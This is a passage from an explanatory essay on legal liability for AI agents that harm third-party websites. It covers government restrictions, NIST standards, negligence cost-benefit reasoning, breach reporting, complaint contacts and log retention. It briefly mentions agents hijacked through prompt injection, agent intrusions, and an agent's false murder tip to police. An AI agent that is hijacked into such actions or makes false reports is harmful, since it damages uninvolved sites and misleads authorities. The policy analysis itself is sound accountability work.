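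Goldman warns that if such terms are too powerful, people could accidentally incur serious liability by not checking whether each service allows their agents. Goldman also asks why the law shouldn't support a site that has clearly stated its wishes, but cautions that site operators tend to claim more control than they need.

### Warnings, restrictions and standards

Governments have mostly acted to protect the people and organisations that use agents.

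| Official action | Date | Force | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese restrictions on OpenClaw | March 2026 | Binding on state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks | Protect those organisations |
| Alert from China's computer emergency centre | March 2026 | Warning | Protect OpenClaw's owners |
| Joint guidance from several governments' cyber agencies | 2026 | Advice | Help organisations use agents safely |
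| AI Agent Standards Initiative of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Since February 2026 | Voluntary standards | Make agents secure and identifiable |

Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) report in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that the Chinese alert warned of serious security risks from OpenClaw, and that the joint guidance classed autonomous agent frameworks as critical routes for attack. Their own guide offers owners seven practical steps and a skill that automates some of the settings. Owners who follow such advice are less likely to have their agents hijacked, which also helps other sites. But the advice doesn't give the hotel in Rome a right to compensation or an explanation.

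China's restrictions have a similar limit. A bank that keeps OpenClaw off its computers has fewer agents that could trouble other sites, but the restrictions don't require the bank to answer those sites' complaints. NIST's work on agent identity could help sites more directly, because the hotel needs to know which company to contact, but a standard for identifying agents wouldn't oblige that company to reply.

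### Who should bear the cost

Companies that run agents can point to their permission settings, their warnings and the money they pay people who find faults. They can also argue that the owner chose the task and connected the accounts, and that the attacker committed the wrong. If Meta had to pay for everything a hijacked agent did, it would in effect be insuring the web against crime, and might remove useful features in response. The appeals judges in Amazon's case had a similar concern, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

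Critics reply that a warning to subscribers can't bind people who never subscribed. They are right about contracts, since the hotel accepted neither Muse's terms nor its risks. Meta's bug bounty has a similar gap. It pays for reports of prompt injections that affect a user, so a fault that harms only a hotel may not qualify.

The stronger argument for making platforms pay is that they can prevent harm more cheaply than owners can. US judges sometimes assess negligence by comparing the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

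*B* < *PL*

Suppose each agent has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a €6,000 loss to a site. The expected loss is six cents per agent, so few owners would spend a minute trying to prevent it. Across ten million agents, the expected loss is €600,000 a year. A safeguard that cost the platform €200,000 and prevented half the losses would save sites €300,000. But the platform would profit from building the safeguard only if it had to pay for more than two-thirds of those losses.

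This argument works for Meta and OpenAI, which can change the safeguards on all their agents at once, but it works poorly for OpenClaw, whose foundation can't make owners install an update. Holding the foundation liable might end a free project and still compensate few sites. The hotel would then have to rely on the owner, who may be unable to pay.

### Reports, contacts and logs

A site can't claim against anyone until it knows whose agent caused the damage, and existing data breach rules don't help it find out. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the organisation responsible for personal data normally has to report a breach to a regulator within 72 hours. If an agent exposed the details of a hotel's guests, the hotel would have to report the breach, not the company whose agent got in.

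A reporting rule for agents could require the company to tell an affected site soon after discovering an intrusion, a false statement or serious disruption. A 72-hour deadline would have removed most of the delay before the Philadelphia police heard about the false murder tip. The rule would have to define "serious", because companies would otherwise decide for themselves, as Google did with Gemini's intrusions. It would also need to exclude trivial events, or small sites would receive more reports than they could read. A deadline that starts at discovery wouldn't help with incidents the company hasn't noticed.

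Contact points would help when the site notices a problem first. Even if signed requests had shown the German wiki's moderator that the agents were OpenAI's, the moderator would still have needed someone at OpenAI to read the complaint and stop the agents. Some complaints would be false, perhaps from a business that wanted to keep a rival's agent away, so the platform could slow the agent down at once and investigate before stopping it completely.

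Logs would help establish what caused the damage if the platform kept them long enough. If the hotel complained on 1 July and the platform kept logs for 30 days, it would still have the record of the 3 June reservations but not of the page the agent read on 20 May. Keeping logs for 90 days would preserve both records. The logs would also have to connect the page to the reservations, because an attack through an agent's legitimate access can look like normal activity, as Zheng and colleagues point out.

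Such logs reveal much about the owner's private life, so the hotel should receive only the entries about its own case. OpenClaw stores its logs on the owner's computer, and an owner who might have to pay the hotel €6,000 has a good reason to delete them.
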